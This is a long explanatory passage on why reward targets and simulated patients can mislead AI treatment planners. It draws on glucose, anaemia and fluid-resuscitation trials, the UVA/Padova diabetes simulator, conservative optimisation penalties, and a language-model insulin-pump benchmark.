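Severe illness raises blood glucose even in people without diabetes, and patients with high glucose die more often. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe's group in Leuven, Belgium, tried to bring glucose down to 80 to 110 mg per decilitre, roughly the range of a healthy person before breakfast. Most of the trial's 1,548 patients were recovering from surgery. In the comparison group, nurses started insulin only when glucose rose above 215. According to *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*, tight control cut deaths in hospital by 34%, bloodstream infections by 46% and kidney failure requiring dialysis or similar treatment by 41%. Professional bodies soon recommended tight control.

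*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, with 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals. Half had a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL. For the other half, staff gave insulin only when glucose rose above 180, and reduced and then stopped it when glucose fell below 144. Tight control caused about one extra death for every 38 patients treated.

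The TGC-fast trial, published in 2023, tested tight blood sugar control again with better tools. It included 9,230 patients in Belgian intensive care units, and nurses used a computer algorithm to determine insulin doses for the tightly controlled group.

| Trial | Tight target (mg/dL) | Comparison group: insulin started above | Deaths, tight v comparison | Glucose of 40 or less, tight v comparison |
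|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2001 | 80–110 | 215 | 7.2% v 10.9% (in hospital) | 5.1% v 0.8% |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 81–108 | 180 | 27.5% v 24.9% (90 days) | 6.8% v 0.5% |
| TGC-fast, 2023 | 80–110 | 215 | 10.5% v 10.1% (90 days) | 1.0% v 0.7% |

Nearly the same target therefore reduced deaths in one trial, increased them in another and made no clear difference in the third. Differences in feeding probably explain some of this. The Leuven patients received a lot of glucose through a drip from their first day, so insulin may have been undoing harm from the feeding. Most NICE-SUGAR patients were fed through the gut. In TGC-fast, neither group was fed into a vein early, and the benefit seen in 2001 did not return.

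Dangerously low glucose is the most obvious possible cause of the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR, but it was also common in Leuven's tight group, which had fewer deaths than the comparison group. Another possible cause is the insulin itself. In NICE-SUGAR, the tight group received an average of 50 units a day and the comparison group 17. The tight group had 78 more deaths overall and 76 more from cardiovascular causes. Finfer and colleagues suggest that lowering glucose with insulin may harm the heart and circulation, but they did not design the trial to test this, and the overall pattern of causes of death did not differ significantly between the groups.

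Patients spent about four days on the trial's treatment, but the harm became clear only at 90 days. At 28 days, 22.3% of the tight group and 20.8% of the comparison group had died, a difference that could easily be chance. A planner scored on glucose alone would have looked excellent throughout, since average glucose was 115 in the tight group and 144 in the comparison group.

Of the three trials, TGC-fast most closely resembles a planner in use. Its algorithm kept patients' glucose near the target and largely prevented low glucose, which made the target much safer to reach. But reaching it neither saved lives nor got patients out of intensive care sooner.

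### Blood glucose over years of diabetes

In people with diabetes, doctors track average glucose with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached. HbA1c reflects the previous two or three months and is below about 6% in healthy people.

The best evidence for moving patients closer to normal comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), published in 1993. It followed 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 13 to 39, for an average of six and a half years. The intensive-treatment group used an insulin pump or at least three injections a day and adjusted doses based on frequent glucose tests. The other group had one or two injections a day. HbA1c settled at about 7% with intensive treatment and 9% without. Among people who had no eye damage at the start, intensive treatment reduced the risk of developing it by 76%. It also reduced nerve damage by 60%. However,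 severe low glucose was about three times as common with intensive treatment.

Most diabetes specialists consider that trade-off worthwhile, and it is a strong argument against treating every move towards normal as suspect. But although the goal was a normal HbA1c, fewer than one in twenty of the intensively treated patients kept their average in that range. The trial therefore showed the value of lowering HbA1c from 9% to 7%, but provides little evidence about lowering it from 7% to 6%.

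The ACCORD trial, published in 2008, tested the effect of lowering blood glucose to near-normal levels in 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their average age was 62. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6% and reached 6.4%, while the standard group aimed for 7 to 7.9% and reached 7.5%. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after three and a half years, when 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common with intensive treatment, so it probably had some of the benefit doctors expected. More than a quarter of the intensive group gained over 10 kg, and 10.5% had an episode of low glucose that needed medical help, compared with 3.5% of the standard group.

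Age and existing disease probably matter here. A 25-year-old has decades to benefit from healthier eyes and nerves, and usually has a heart that can withstand an episode of low glucose. Many of ACCORD's patients had less time to benefit and hearts less able to withstand such an episode.

### Anaemia in kidney disease

Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys release too little, so haemoglobin falls and patients become tired and breathless. Epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone, can raise haemoglobin. In observational studies, patients with haemoglobin of about 11 to 13 g per decilitre survived longer than those with 9 to 10 (Strippoli, 2010, *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events*), so raising haemoglobin to normal seemed a natural goal.

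*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports CHOIR, a trial that compared haemoglobin targets of 13.5 and 11.3 in 1,432 patients who were not on dialysis. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the higher-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or entered hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group. The rate of these events was about a third higher in the higher-target group (hazard ratio 1.34). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.74, so the true increase may be small. Quality of life was no better with the higher target.

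Randomisation had also left the groups somewhat unequal. According to *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression*, critics noticed that more patients in the higher-target group had a history of high blood pressure or heart bypass surgery, and their heart failure was more severe. These imbalances could account for part of the difference.

Two other trials make it hard to dismiss the result. *Normalization of Hemoglobin Level in Patients with Chronic Kidney Disease and Anemia* (Drueke, Locatelli and colleagues, 2006) described CREATE, which assigned 603 patients to a normal hemoglobin target of 13 to 15 or a subnormal one of 10.5 to 11.5. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the rate of first cardiovascular events was 19.3% with the normal target and 15.6% with the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. More patients with the normal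 target went on to dialysis. The normal-target group reported better quality of life in the first year, but the advantage then shrank.

The largest of the three trials, TREAT, was published in 2009 and included 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. One group received darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin, with a target haemoglobin of 13. The other received a placebo, and was given darbepoetin only if haemoglobin fell below 9. Deaths and cardiovascular events, taken together, were about equally common in both groups, but 101 patients in the darbepoetin group had a stroke, compared with 53 in the placebo group.

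In CHOIR, the higher-target group received 79% more of the drug than the lower-target group but, on average, still ended almost 1 g per decilitre below its haemoglobin target. *Erythropoiesis stimulating agents and reno-protection* gives the average weekly doses as 11,215 units in the higher-target group and 6,276 in the lower-target group. Haemoglobin started at 10.1 g per decilitre in both groups and rose to 12.6 in the higher-target group and 11.3 in the lower-target group.

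A fixed target gives the most drug to the patients who respond least. Suppose one patient with a haemoglobin of 10 needs 5,000 units a week to reach 12.5, and another reaches only 11 on 20,000. A rule that raises the dose whenever haemoglobin is below 13.5 will soon raise the poor responder's dose to the maximum the protocol allows. In CHOIR the maximum was 20,000 units a week in both groups (Singh, Szczech and Tang, *Supplementary Appendix*, 2006). A planner rewarded only for closeness to 13.5 would do the same, and without a maximum it would go higher. Poor response often goes with inflammation or other serious illness, so these patients may also be the least able to tolerate a high dose.

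### Fluid and blood pressure in shock

In shock, too little blood reaches the organs. The usual emergency treatment is a bolus, a large volume of fluid run quickly into a vein. It often warms the hands and strengthens the pulse within minutes. *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011) reports the FEAST trial, in which doctors in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania treated 3,141 feverish children with signs of poor circulation. A third received a bolus of salt water, a third a bolus of albumin (a blood protein in solution), and a third only a slow maintenance drip. The boluses were 20 to 40 ml per kilogram of body weight.

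The trial's safety committee stopped recruitment early. Within 48 hours, 10.6% of the children given albumin had died, as had 10.5% of those given salt water and 7.3% of those given no bolus.

The boluses helped resolve shock, as doctors expect them to. Maitland, George and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, found that after one hour the signs of shock had gone in 43% of the children given a bolus and in 32% of the others. Children whose shock resolved were also less likely to die (4% against 10%). From these two results alone, one would predict that boluses save lives.

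A planner using the method from the AI Clinician example could make this mistake. Suppose it has two states after an hour, "shock resolved" and "shock persists", with death rates of 4% and 10%, and ignores deaths in the first hour. Shock resolves in 43% of children with a bolus and 32% without one, so the expected death rate is 0.43 × 4 + 0.57 × 10 = 7.4% with a bolus and 0.32 × 4 + 0.68 × 10 = 8.1% without. The planner would choose the bolus because its calculated death rate is 0.7 percentage points lower, but in the trial boluses raised mortality by 3.3 points. The calculation fails because it uses the same death rate for all children in a given state, whether or not they received a bolus. In the trial, mortality was higher after a bolus in both states, although the evidence was borderline for children whose shock had resolved.

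Researchers still disagree about why the children died. Maitland's group expected to find that excess fluid had filled the lungs or made the brain swell. Instead, they found mostly deaths from failing circulation, which occurred in 4.6% of the children given a bolus and 2.6% of those not given one. They suggest that restoring blood flow very fast may itself do damage, and that shock may partly be an adaptation that keeps a sick child alive for a while.

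Levin, Cunnington and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of saline or albumin fluid bolus in resuscitation*, re-analysed the same data and attributed the harm to the fluid's effects on other organs. They scored each child's breathing, circulation and brain function from vital signs. An hour after treatment began, boluses had improved the circulation score but worsened the other two. A day later, children given a bolus had more chloride and more acid in their blood. Both fluids contained a lot of chloride, and the group recommends avoiding such fluids and testing smaller volumes of ones that limit acid build-up.

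Part of that analysis is weaker than it looks. When blood pressure rises and heart rate falls, the circulation score improves and the brain score, which is meant to detect pressure in the skull, worsens by the same number of points. If a child's systolic pressure rises by 5 and the heart slows by 10 beats a minute, the circulation score improves by 15 and the brain score worsens by 15, even if nothing in the brain has changed. The findings on breathing and blood chemistry don't have this problem.

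The FEAST hospitals had no intensive care and could ventilate children only with hand-operated bags, and more than half the children had malaria. Many doctors in richer countries therefore doubt that the result applies to their patients.

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, a trial in much better-equipped hospitals. It enrolled 1,000 adults with septic shock at 51 sites. All the patients had already received at least a litre of fluid. One group then started vasopressors at once and received little more fluid. The other received more fluid first and vasopressors later if needed. Over 24 hours, the median volume of fluid was 1.1 litres in the first group and 2.2 litres in the second.

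Both groups spent a median of 76 of the following 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of patients given early vasopressors had died, compared with 14.4% of those given more fluid, a difference that chance could easily explain. The clearest difference was fluid in the lungs, which doctors reported in 0.6% of the vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group. Staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, and Peake and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the difference.

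ARISE FLUIDS tested giving less fluid and more vasopressor, a shift the AI Clinician's policy also made. But the trial tested this only in the first day and used one strategy for everyone in a group, so it can't refute a policy that tailors doses to each patient. Still, the result makes it less likely that the shift alone would save many lives.

### Was it the target or the dose?

Researchers who assign patients to a target also assign them to everything needed to reach it. Finfer and colleagues call such a trial "a test of a complex strategy". In NICE-SUGAR, the group assigned to tight glucose control had lower glucose, received three times as much insulin and had many more episodes of severe low glucose, and researchers cannot tell from the trial which of these killed people.

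What a planner's builder should fix depends on what caused the harm. If a glucose of 100 is itself bad for critically ill patients, the target has to go up. If the insulin did the damage, the same glucose might be safe when patients reach it with less insulin, for example because they receive less sugar in their feed. If the harm came from glucose falling too low, more frequent measurement might be enough. If correcting too fast caused the harm, as Maitland's group suspects for fluid, the planner needs a limit on how fast a reading may change.

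Researchers have tried to separate these explanations retrospectively. In *Outcome benefit of intensive insulin therapy in the critically ill*, Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues compared insulin dose with glucose level in the Leuven data and credited most of the benefit to the lower glucose. In a 2008 secondary analysis by several of the CHOIR investigators, patients on high doses of epoetin had more deaths and cardiovascular events. Patients who reached their assigned haemoglobin did better than those who did not, and among those who reached it, the higher target brought no detectable extra risk. Similarly, the extra deaths in ACCORD were mainly among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7%.

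When patients are compared by how well they responded, the dose, or difficulty reaching the target, looks more dangerous than the reading itself. But randomisation doesn't protect this comparison, because patients weren't assigned to respond well or badly. Suppose a drug is harmless. Half the patients are robust, reach the target on a low dose, and have a 5% death rate. The other half are frail, need a high dose, and have a 20% death rate. Patients on high doses then die four times as often because they are frailer. Statistical adjustment helps only as far as the records capture frailty.

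A better test varies the dose on purpose. Strippoli noted in 2010 that no randomised trial had tested whether the dose of epoetin, rather than the haemoglobin target, caused the harm, and designed a trial that gave dialysis patients a high or a low fixed dose. Fixing the dose prevents doctors from raising it for patients who respond poorly. But the higher dose also raises haemoglobin more, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two.

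The cleanest design would bring two groups to the same reading by different means, and ARISE FLUIDS came close. Doctors chose the blood pressure target in both groups, and vital signs and laboratory values changed in similar ways, so the difference in lung fluid, if real, came from the treatment rather than the blood pressure it achieved. The trial therefore cannot show which blood pressure is best.

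### Choosing a target for a planner

Evidence that sick people benefit when a drug brings them into the normal range has to come from outcomes in the kind of patients the planner will treat, not from the range itself. DCCT can support a lower glucose target for a young adult with type 1 diabetes, but not for a 62-year-old with type 2 diabetes and heart disease, or for anyone in intensive care.

A target also applies only to the treatment that patients in the trial received. In its guideline on anaemia of chronic kidney disease, the UK's Renal Association suggests that its haemoglobin targets apply only to patients on epoetin or similar drugs, not to those who receive only iron. A haemoglobin of 13 may therefore be too high for a patient on epoetin but no cause for concern in a patient who receives only iron. A reward based on haemoglobin alone would score both patients the same. The tube-feeding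 planner described earlier has a similar problem, because trials of insulin can't establish whether the planner's ideal glucose of 140 is a good level to reach by feeding a patient less.

These trials do not support leaving abnormal values untreated, either. The comparison group in NICE-SUGAR received insulin when glucose rose above 180 mg/dL, so the result favours moderate treatment over tight control. A reward based on this result could give the maximum score to any glucose from 144 to 180 mg/dL, so the planner would not score higher by using insulin to bring glucose from that range down to normal.

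All these trials gave one target to a whole group, so supporters of learned planners can fairly object that a planner could find the patients who benefit from a tighter one. This remains possible after NICE-SUGAR, in which 9.7% of trauma patients died with tight control and 12.3% with the looser target, though the evidence that trauma patients respond differently was weak. But a planner would have to learn such a difference from outcomes, because a reward for normal glucose contains no information about which patients benefit.

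For many readings, no one has compared targets in a trial, but a developer still has to choose one. A small pilot study would not reveal that a target was as harmful as the tighter one in NICE-SUGAR. Among 100 patients treated to that tighter target, the trial's results imply two or three deaths beyond the 25 or so otherwise expected, while chance alone commonly moves the total up or down by four.

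## How far can a simulated patient be trusted?

A trial needs thousands of volunteers and often several years to detect two or three extra deaths per hundred patients. A computer can simulate the same comparison overnight. Vettoretti points out that trials of insulin treatments are often too small and too short to observe rare dangers such as severe low glucose, while a simulation can follow many patients for a long time. But a simulated patient responds to a dose only in ways that its makers programmed or its data contained, so a planner can pass every simulated test and still harm real patients who respond differently.

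### Equations or data

Some simulators consist of equations for known processes, such as how fast the stomach empties or how strongly insulin acts on muscle, with constants estimated from experiments. Others are statistical models, usually neural networks, fitted to records of how patients changed after treatment. The AI Clinician's table of how often patients moved between clusters was a crude example. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds with one expression, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the patient's present state and the treatment.

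An equation can give a sensible answer for a dose that nobody in the data received, as long as the mechanism still works the same way at that dose. It can go wrong when it leaves out something that matters. A neural network can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but nothing keeps its predictions physiologically plausible far from its data. Its predictions can also reflect how doctors chose treatments rather than what the treatments did. If doctors gave a drug mainly to dying patients, the network may simulate the drug as if it caused the deaths. MedGym, the sepsis simulator described earlier, combines the two methods and can have the weaknesses of both. A digital twin is a simulator that researchers adjust to copy one person.

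Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. If a sepsis simulator overestimates the patient's health by 2% at every four-hour step, the error after 72 hours is 1.02¹⁸ − 1, or about 43%. Liu and colleagues warn that predictions over long periods can become unreliable.

### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The best-studied simulated patients have type 1 diabetes and come from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version. Its equations model how glucose from a meal passes through the stomach and gut into the blood. In the model, the brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, muscle and fat use more when insulin is present, the liver makes glucose unless insulin suppresses it, and the kidneys excrete glucose when its level in the blood is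 high enough. Injected insulin takes time to travel from under the skin into the blood. The software also simulates the errors of three glucose sensors and the stepwise delivery of two insulin pumps.

Each of the 300 simulated patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) is a list of constants for these equations. According to Visentin's *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (2016), the constants came originally from 204 people without diabetes, in whom researchers had estimated how fast glucose entered and left the blood. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that the team kept the variation between those people but shifted the averages. For instance, they assumed that children respond more strongly to insulin than adults, and adolescents less strongly. They then drew the simulated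 patients at random.

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of algorithms that control insulin pumps. In April it allowed a human trial of one such algorithm based on simulations alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large and varied simulated population would represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals would, and would let developers test extreme situations. They also warned that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients, and said simulation must come before clinical trials but cannot replace them.

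### Why it missed low glucose

*The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that patients in closed-loop trials, where an algorithm controlled the insulin pump, had low glucose much more often than simulated patients. Dalla Man and colleagues think the cause was probably how the simulator's equations handled insulin when glucose was already low. In the 2008 version, as glucose fell, muscle and fat took up less of it and the liver made more, which slowed the fall. But in earlier experiments on people with type 1 diabetes, insulin became more powerful once glucose dropped below a threshold. A dose that left a simulated patient at a harmless 75 mg per decilitre might have taken a real one to 60.

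The source data could hardly have shown this, since glucose seldom falls so low after a meal in people without diabetes. The choice of resting glucose probably added to the error. It averaged about 140 in the simulated patients, while the target in the team's later closed-loop trials was about 120, so the simulated patients started some 20 points further from dangerously low levels.

The 2013 revision changed both. Below the resting level, the new equations multiply insulin's effect on glucose uptake by 1 + r × risk, where r is a constant for each patient. The risk is zero at the resting level, grows as glucose falls, and stops growing once glucose reaches 60. The team lowered the average resting glucose to 120 and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too low. They also changed how the software calculates each simulated patient's meal dose and discarded implausible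 patients.

Dalla Man and colleagues checked the new insulin term against data from 32 patients whose glucose other researchers had deliberately lowered to 50. They fitted a simpler model containing the term to the readings down to 60 and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were lower than the patients' measured glucose. The team had expected this because the simpler model lacked the body's defences against low glucose. That explanation is plausible, but the same gap would appear if the new term were too strong.

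### The test against 24 patients

Visentin compared both versions with 24 adults who had eaten dinner and breakfast in hospital on two occasions, 96 meals in all. For each meal, all 100 simulated adults received the same carbohydrate and insulin as the real patient. He then picked the simulated adult whose glucose curve was closest to the real patient's.

| | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
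|---|---|---|---|
| Low readings matched accurately or with a harmless error | | 86.4% | 40.7% |
| Episodes of low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.04% | 6.22% | 2.52% |

The revision helped. The 2008 version produced only about half as many episodes of low glucose as the patients had. The 2013 version came close on the number of episodes but kept glucose low for about 50% longer than in reality, an error that at least overstates the risk rather than understating it.

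At normal and high glucose, both versions were accurate or made only a harmless error for more than 99% of readings. The 2008 version's errors were concentrated at low glucose, where a patient can lose consciousness. Most readings fall outside that range, so the version's overall agreement would still have looked excellent.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Visentin chose the best match for each patient from 100 simulated adults after seeing the patient's real curve. It shows that each real patient resembles at least one simulated adult after one meal. No simulated adult could match the same patient at both dinner and breakfast. The matched adults also differed from the real patients by 67% on average in how much insulin they needed for a given meal. Visentin attributes part of that difference to real patients whose usual doses were wrong for them.

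### Matching a curve and predicting a dose

Treatment planning requires predicting what would happen under a dose the patient did not receive. A simulator can match a recorded curve perfectly and still get that prediction wrong.

Suppose a patient starts with a blood glucose of 120 mg per decilitre, eats, injects 5 units of insulin and ends at 170. One explanation is that the meal raised glucose by 150 and each unit of insulin lowered it by 20. Another is that the meal raised it by 250 and each unit lowered it by 40. Both fit the record exactly. If the planner simulates 8 units for the same meal, it predicts a final glucose of 110 under the first explanation and 50 under the second.

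The same ambiguity appears in the real model. In a second study, Visentin fitted its equations to data from 47 patients over 141 hospital stays, and the fit explained about 96% of the variation in glucose on average. To get this fit, he had to let food absorption and insulin sensitivity differ between meals. He notes that many combinations of constants can produce the same glucose curve when researchers measure only glucose and insulin. He chose among them by favouring values close to those already in the simulator. The fit is therefore stronger evidence for the form of the equations than for any one patient's predicted response to a new dose.

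A harder test is to fix the constants first and then predict data that were not used to choose them. Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, randomly selected five patients from a six-month insulin pump trial. They estimated each patient's constants from ten days of data and replayed the insulin doses recorded on the other 170 days. In their example, simulated glucose followed the real curve well for six hours and then drifted away, which they attributed to meals and activity missing from the simulation. Of the two simulators they used, UVA/Padova kept glucose mostly between 100 and 300 and reproduced the extremes poorly, perhaps because its many constants are hard to estimate from such data.

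Replay still tests only the doses that patients received. If a planner gives a different dose, the recorded glucose no longer applies, and the developer has to trust the simulator's prediction.

Zhou and colleagues then let two control programs choose the doses for simulated patients. An open-source controller called OpenAPS kept glucose between 70 and 180 for 93.49% of the time, and a simple formula for background and mealtime insulin did so for 79.46%, compared with 66.18% in the trial. Much of the formula's 13-point advantage probably came from simulated patients who were easier to treat, although the group presents the results as an improvement on the trial's controllers. When the group fed the formula the trial's glucose readings, its doses were close to those of the real pumps. With that formula, the simulated patients spent only 0.05% of the time below 70, compared with 1.75% in the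 trial.

### What the simulated patients lack

The UVA/Padova simulator models glucose, insulin and glucagon. It does not model the heart, so it could not have reproduced the extra deaths under tight glucose control in NICE-SUGAR. It also leaves out other drugs, including steroids, which can raise glucose sharply.

The simulated patients in the 2008 and 2013 versions also never changed, so the same meal and dose produced the same curve at any hour. Dalla Man and colleagues state that FDA had accepted both versions for a single meal only, and that simulating several meals would not give realistic results. Visentin later assigned each simulated patient one of seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, but these patterns came from only 20 real patients, fewer than three per pattern on average. A newer version also includes the early-morning rise in glucose that many people have, according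 to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Visentin and Schiavon say in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* that these changes extend the simulator's valid use to a single day. That is still far shorter than the years people spend wearing insulin pumps, through infections, changes in weight and new medicines.

Exercise can lower glucose for hours, but the UVA/Padova simulator does not model it, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes. Visentin removed the exercise periods from his data before fitting. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* presents simulated patients who exercise. Its developers built them from the data of 20 people and checked them against digital twins of those same 20, so the check provides little evidence about other people.

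People also forget injections, misjudge carbohydrates and eat extra when they feel their glucose falling. A simulator that supplies the exact carbohydrate content of every meal gives the planner better information than most users can.

Rare harms are the hardest to simulate, because they occur only if someone has programmed their cause. A simulator that contains no other drugs will never show a dangerous drug interaction, even over a million simulated days. The 2013 revision also discarded roughly 5% of possible patients, those whose combination of constants lay farthest from the average. This removed physiologically absurd patients, but it may also have removed some who resemble real people with unusual bodies, the patients on whom a planner is most likely to fail.

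### Why optimisation makes errors worse

When doctors use a simulator to check one fixed formula, an error in the simulator matters only if the formula leads to a case the simulator gets wrong. But a planner that picks the best-looking dose tends to pick one whose benefit is overestimated, just as it does when it learns from past records.

Suppose a patient has a glucose of 230 and a target of 110. The planner can give 4 or 5 units of insulin. Its score is minus the distance between the patient's glucose and the target.

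| Dose | Predicted glucose | Predicted score | Real glucose | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 130 | −20 | 130 | −20 |
| 5 units | 105 | −5 | 65 | −45 |

The simulator is right about 4 units, but for 5 units it predicts 105 when the truth is 65, because it misses insulin's stronger effect at low glucose. The planner therefore chooses 5 units, and the patient ends up at 65. If the simulator had instead predicted 65 when the truth was 105, the planner would have chosen 4 units and the patient would have ended up at a fairly safe 130. The two errors are the same size, but only the optimistic one leads the planner to choose a dangerous dose.

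This problem gets worse as a planner compares more options. If several doses are equally good and the simulator scores each with an independent random error of about 10 points, the higher-scoring of two doses will look 6 points better than it is, on average. The average overestimate rises to 15 points with ten doses and 25 with a hundred. A planner that chooses a whole sequence of doses may compare millions of plans.

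Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus (2026) demonstrate the effect in *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* with dexamethasone, a steroid for severe Covid-19. They trained a neural network on patients from a simulator, used it to search for the best dosing plan, and then ran that plan in the original simulator, which served as the ground truth. The plan was far from the best possible, and the simulated patients did not respond as the network had predicted.

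If developers train and test a planner in the same simulator, the test repeats the error. In the example above, 5 units would pass with a score of −5.

### Simulating more patients and more faults

One remedy is to train the planner on more varied simulated patients. If glucose dropped to 65 in half of them after 5 units, the average score for that dose would fall to −25, and the planner would choose 4 units instead. But varying the constants cannot correct an equation that is wrong for everyone. All 300 patients in the 2008 version shared a mistake about low glucose. Testing the planner in a second simulator, with different equations from a different group, has a better chance of exposing such a mistake, unless both groups made it.

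Faults in sensors and pumps are easier to add. Zhou and colleagues searched FDA's records for 2012 to 2021 and found 48 recalls of glucose monitors and 44 of insulin pumps. From these they derived three faults to insert into the control software: a value can drop to zero, stay stuck at an old reading, or gain or lose some amount. In one recall, the cancer drug hydroxyurea could make a glucose sensor read too high. In another, after about two months of use, a device could stop subtracting the correct amount of insulin still active from earlier doses, the error that leads to stacking. The group used such faults to generate 25 years of simulated data for 20 patient profiles, data that nobody could ethically collect from people. These tests cover the kinds of fault that someone has already noticed and reported.

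### Penalties for straying from the data

Another approach accepts that the simulator will be wrong somewhere and makes the planner pay for going where the data are thin. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − c × Γ

Here Γ is an upper estimate of how wrong the learned simulator may be about the next state, given the patient's history and the treatment. It is small where the records contain many similar cases. The constant c sets how cautious the planner is.

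In the insulin example, suppose Γ is 2 for the common dose of 4 units and 20 for the rare dose of 5. With c = 1, the scores become −22 and −25, so the planner chooses 4 units. With c = 0.5, they are −21 and −15, and the planner still chooses the dangerous dose of 5 units. But if 5 units really would have brought the patient to 105, the larger penalty would have made the planner reject the better treatment.

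Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in an artificial three-step treatment problem with 200 recorded patients. The planner did poorly without a penalty, did best with c = 50, and was too cautious with c = 100. The penalty mattered most when the doctors in the data had nearly always made the same choice, which left little data on the alternative. When they had varied their choices, a small penalty or none worked best. With enough data, the value of c hardly mattered.

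When value was estimated from the past records of 16,265 patients with sepsis, a moderate penalty again gave the highest value and a large one reduced it. But no patient received POLAR's treatment. Another limitation is that the reward was the organ-failure score discussed earlier, which includes the vasopressor dose.

Schneider and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole treatment plans in a method they call SigCTO. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

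true cost ≤ predicted cost + λ × mismatch

where the cost is low when the patient does well, the mismatch measures how far the predicted course of the illness departs from the real one, and λ is large enough. A plan with a low total on the right must then have a low true cost. The catch is that nobody can observe the real course under an untried plan, so the method estimates the mismatch from recorded patients.

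On two cancer tasks, where a simulator supplied the true outcomes, the penalty reduced the chosen plans' true score (lower is better) to 7% and 19% of its value without the penalty. On the Covid-19 task, a stronger penalty reduced it to 52%. A penalty based on a poor measure of uncertainty can evidently be worse than none. A rival method, which penalised the learned model's own estimate of its uncertainty, raised the average Covid-19 score to almost twelve times its value without a penalty, though the results varied so much that a few disastrous plans may account for this.

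Intensive care records gave SigCTO weaker support. Its penalty tended to be higher for patients whose course the model predicted badly, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the penalty would miss many bad predictions. Schneider and colleagues also found that the penalty can make plans worse when important patient variables are hidden or when doctors' choices depended strongly on how sick patients were, and both conditions are normal in hospital records. Because the method favours plans close to past practice, it may miss a better treatment that doctors rarely tried, or reinforce a poor habit. Schneider and colleagues say its clinical usefulness has not yet been established.

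### DiabAgent

In *DiabAgent* (November 2026), Li, Li and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated insulin pumps. Their simulator addresses several of the gaps above by including exercise, illness, missed meals, leaking pumps and sensors that drift, but it has only eight basic types of patient. The group built 212 tasks, each lasting three days. Half of the score depended on how long glucose stayed between 72 and 144 mg per decilitre, a narrower range than usual, and the rest on avoiding low glucose and large swings.

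Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which made a decision every hour, scored 73.5 out of 100, while OpenAPS, which made one every 15 minutes, scored 71.2. The other four language models scored between 66.3 and 70.6. The controllers received no information about meals or exercise. In one scenario with a leaking pump, Claude's score rose from 55 to 98 when it also received the times and sizes of meals and written reports of events. This is probably the best argument for using a language model, because a conventional controller cannot directly use written reports.

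In another task, a simulated teenage girl's infusion site leaked, and only 15% of the insulin reached her. Claude attributed the weak response to unreported food or a greater need for insulin and kept giving more insulin. After 13 hours it replaced the infusion set, and delivery recovered. The leak returned twice, but Claude never replaced the set again, and over three days it ordered 60 insulin doses. Her glucose never fell below 70, but it was in the target range only 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS.

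Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator differs from real physiology, which limits what the results can show about patients. They say that a language model giving insulin would need dose limits, an estimate of active insulin and monitoring for low glucose. They plan to simulate individual patients from their real sensor and pump records and check the simulations against held-back data. A lead of 2.3 points is small compared with the errors of other diabetes simulators, so it does not establish that Claude would control a real person's glucose better than OpenAPS. The failure with the leaking pump is more informative, because it came from the model's reasoning about a fault that real pumps also have.

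### Credible for what?

A simulator can be trusted only for particular uses, so FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modelling for medical devices ties credibility to a stated use. A developer first writes down the question the model will help answer and the role it will play. The developer then rates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the decision rests on it compared with other evidence, and on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be.

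That evidence includes checks that the software solves its equations correctly and comparisons with real measurements. The guidance distinguishes comparisons with the data used to set the model's constants from comparisons with independent data. It also covers how closely the test conditions resemble the intended use. Data from the 24 patients who ate measured meals in hospital are reasonable support for simulating a measured meal in hospital, but poor support for simulating a month at home with a planner that gives doses no patient in the study received.

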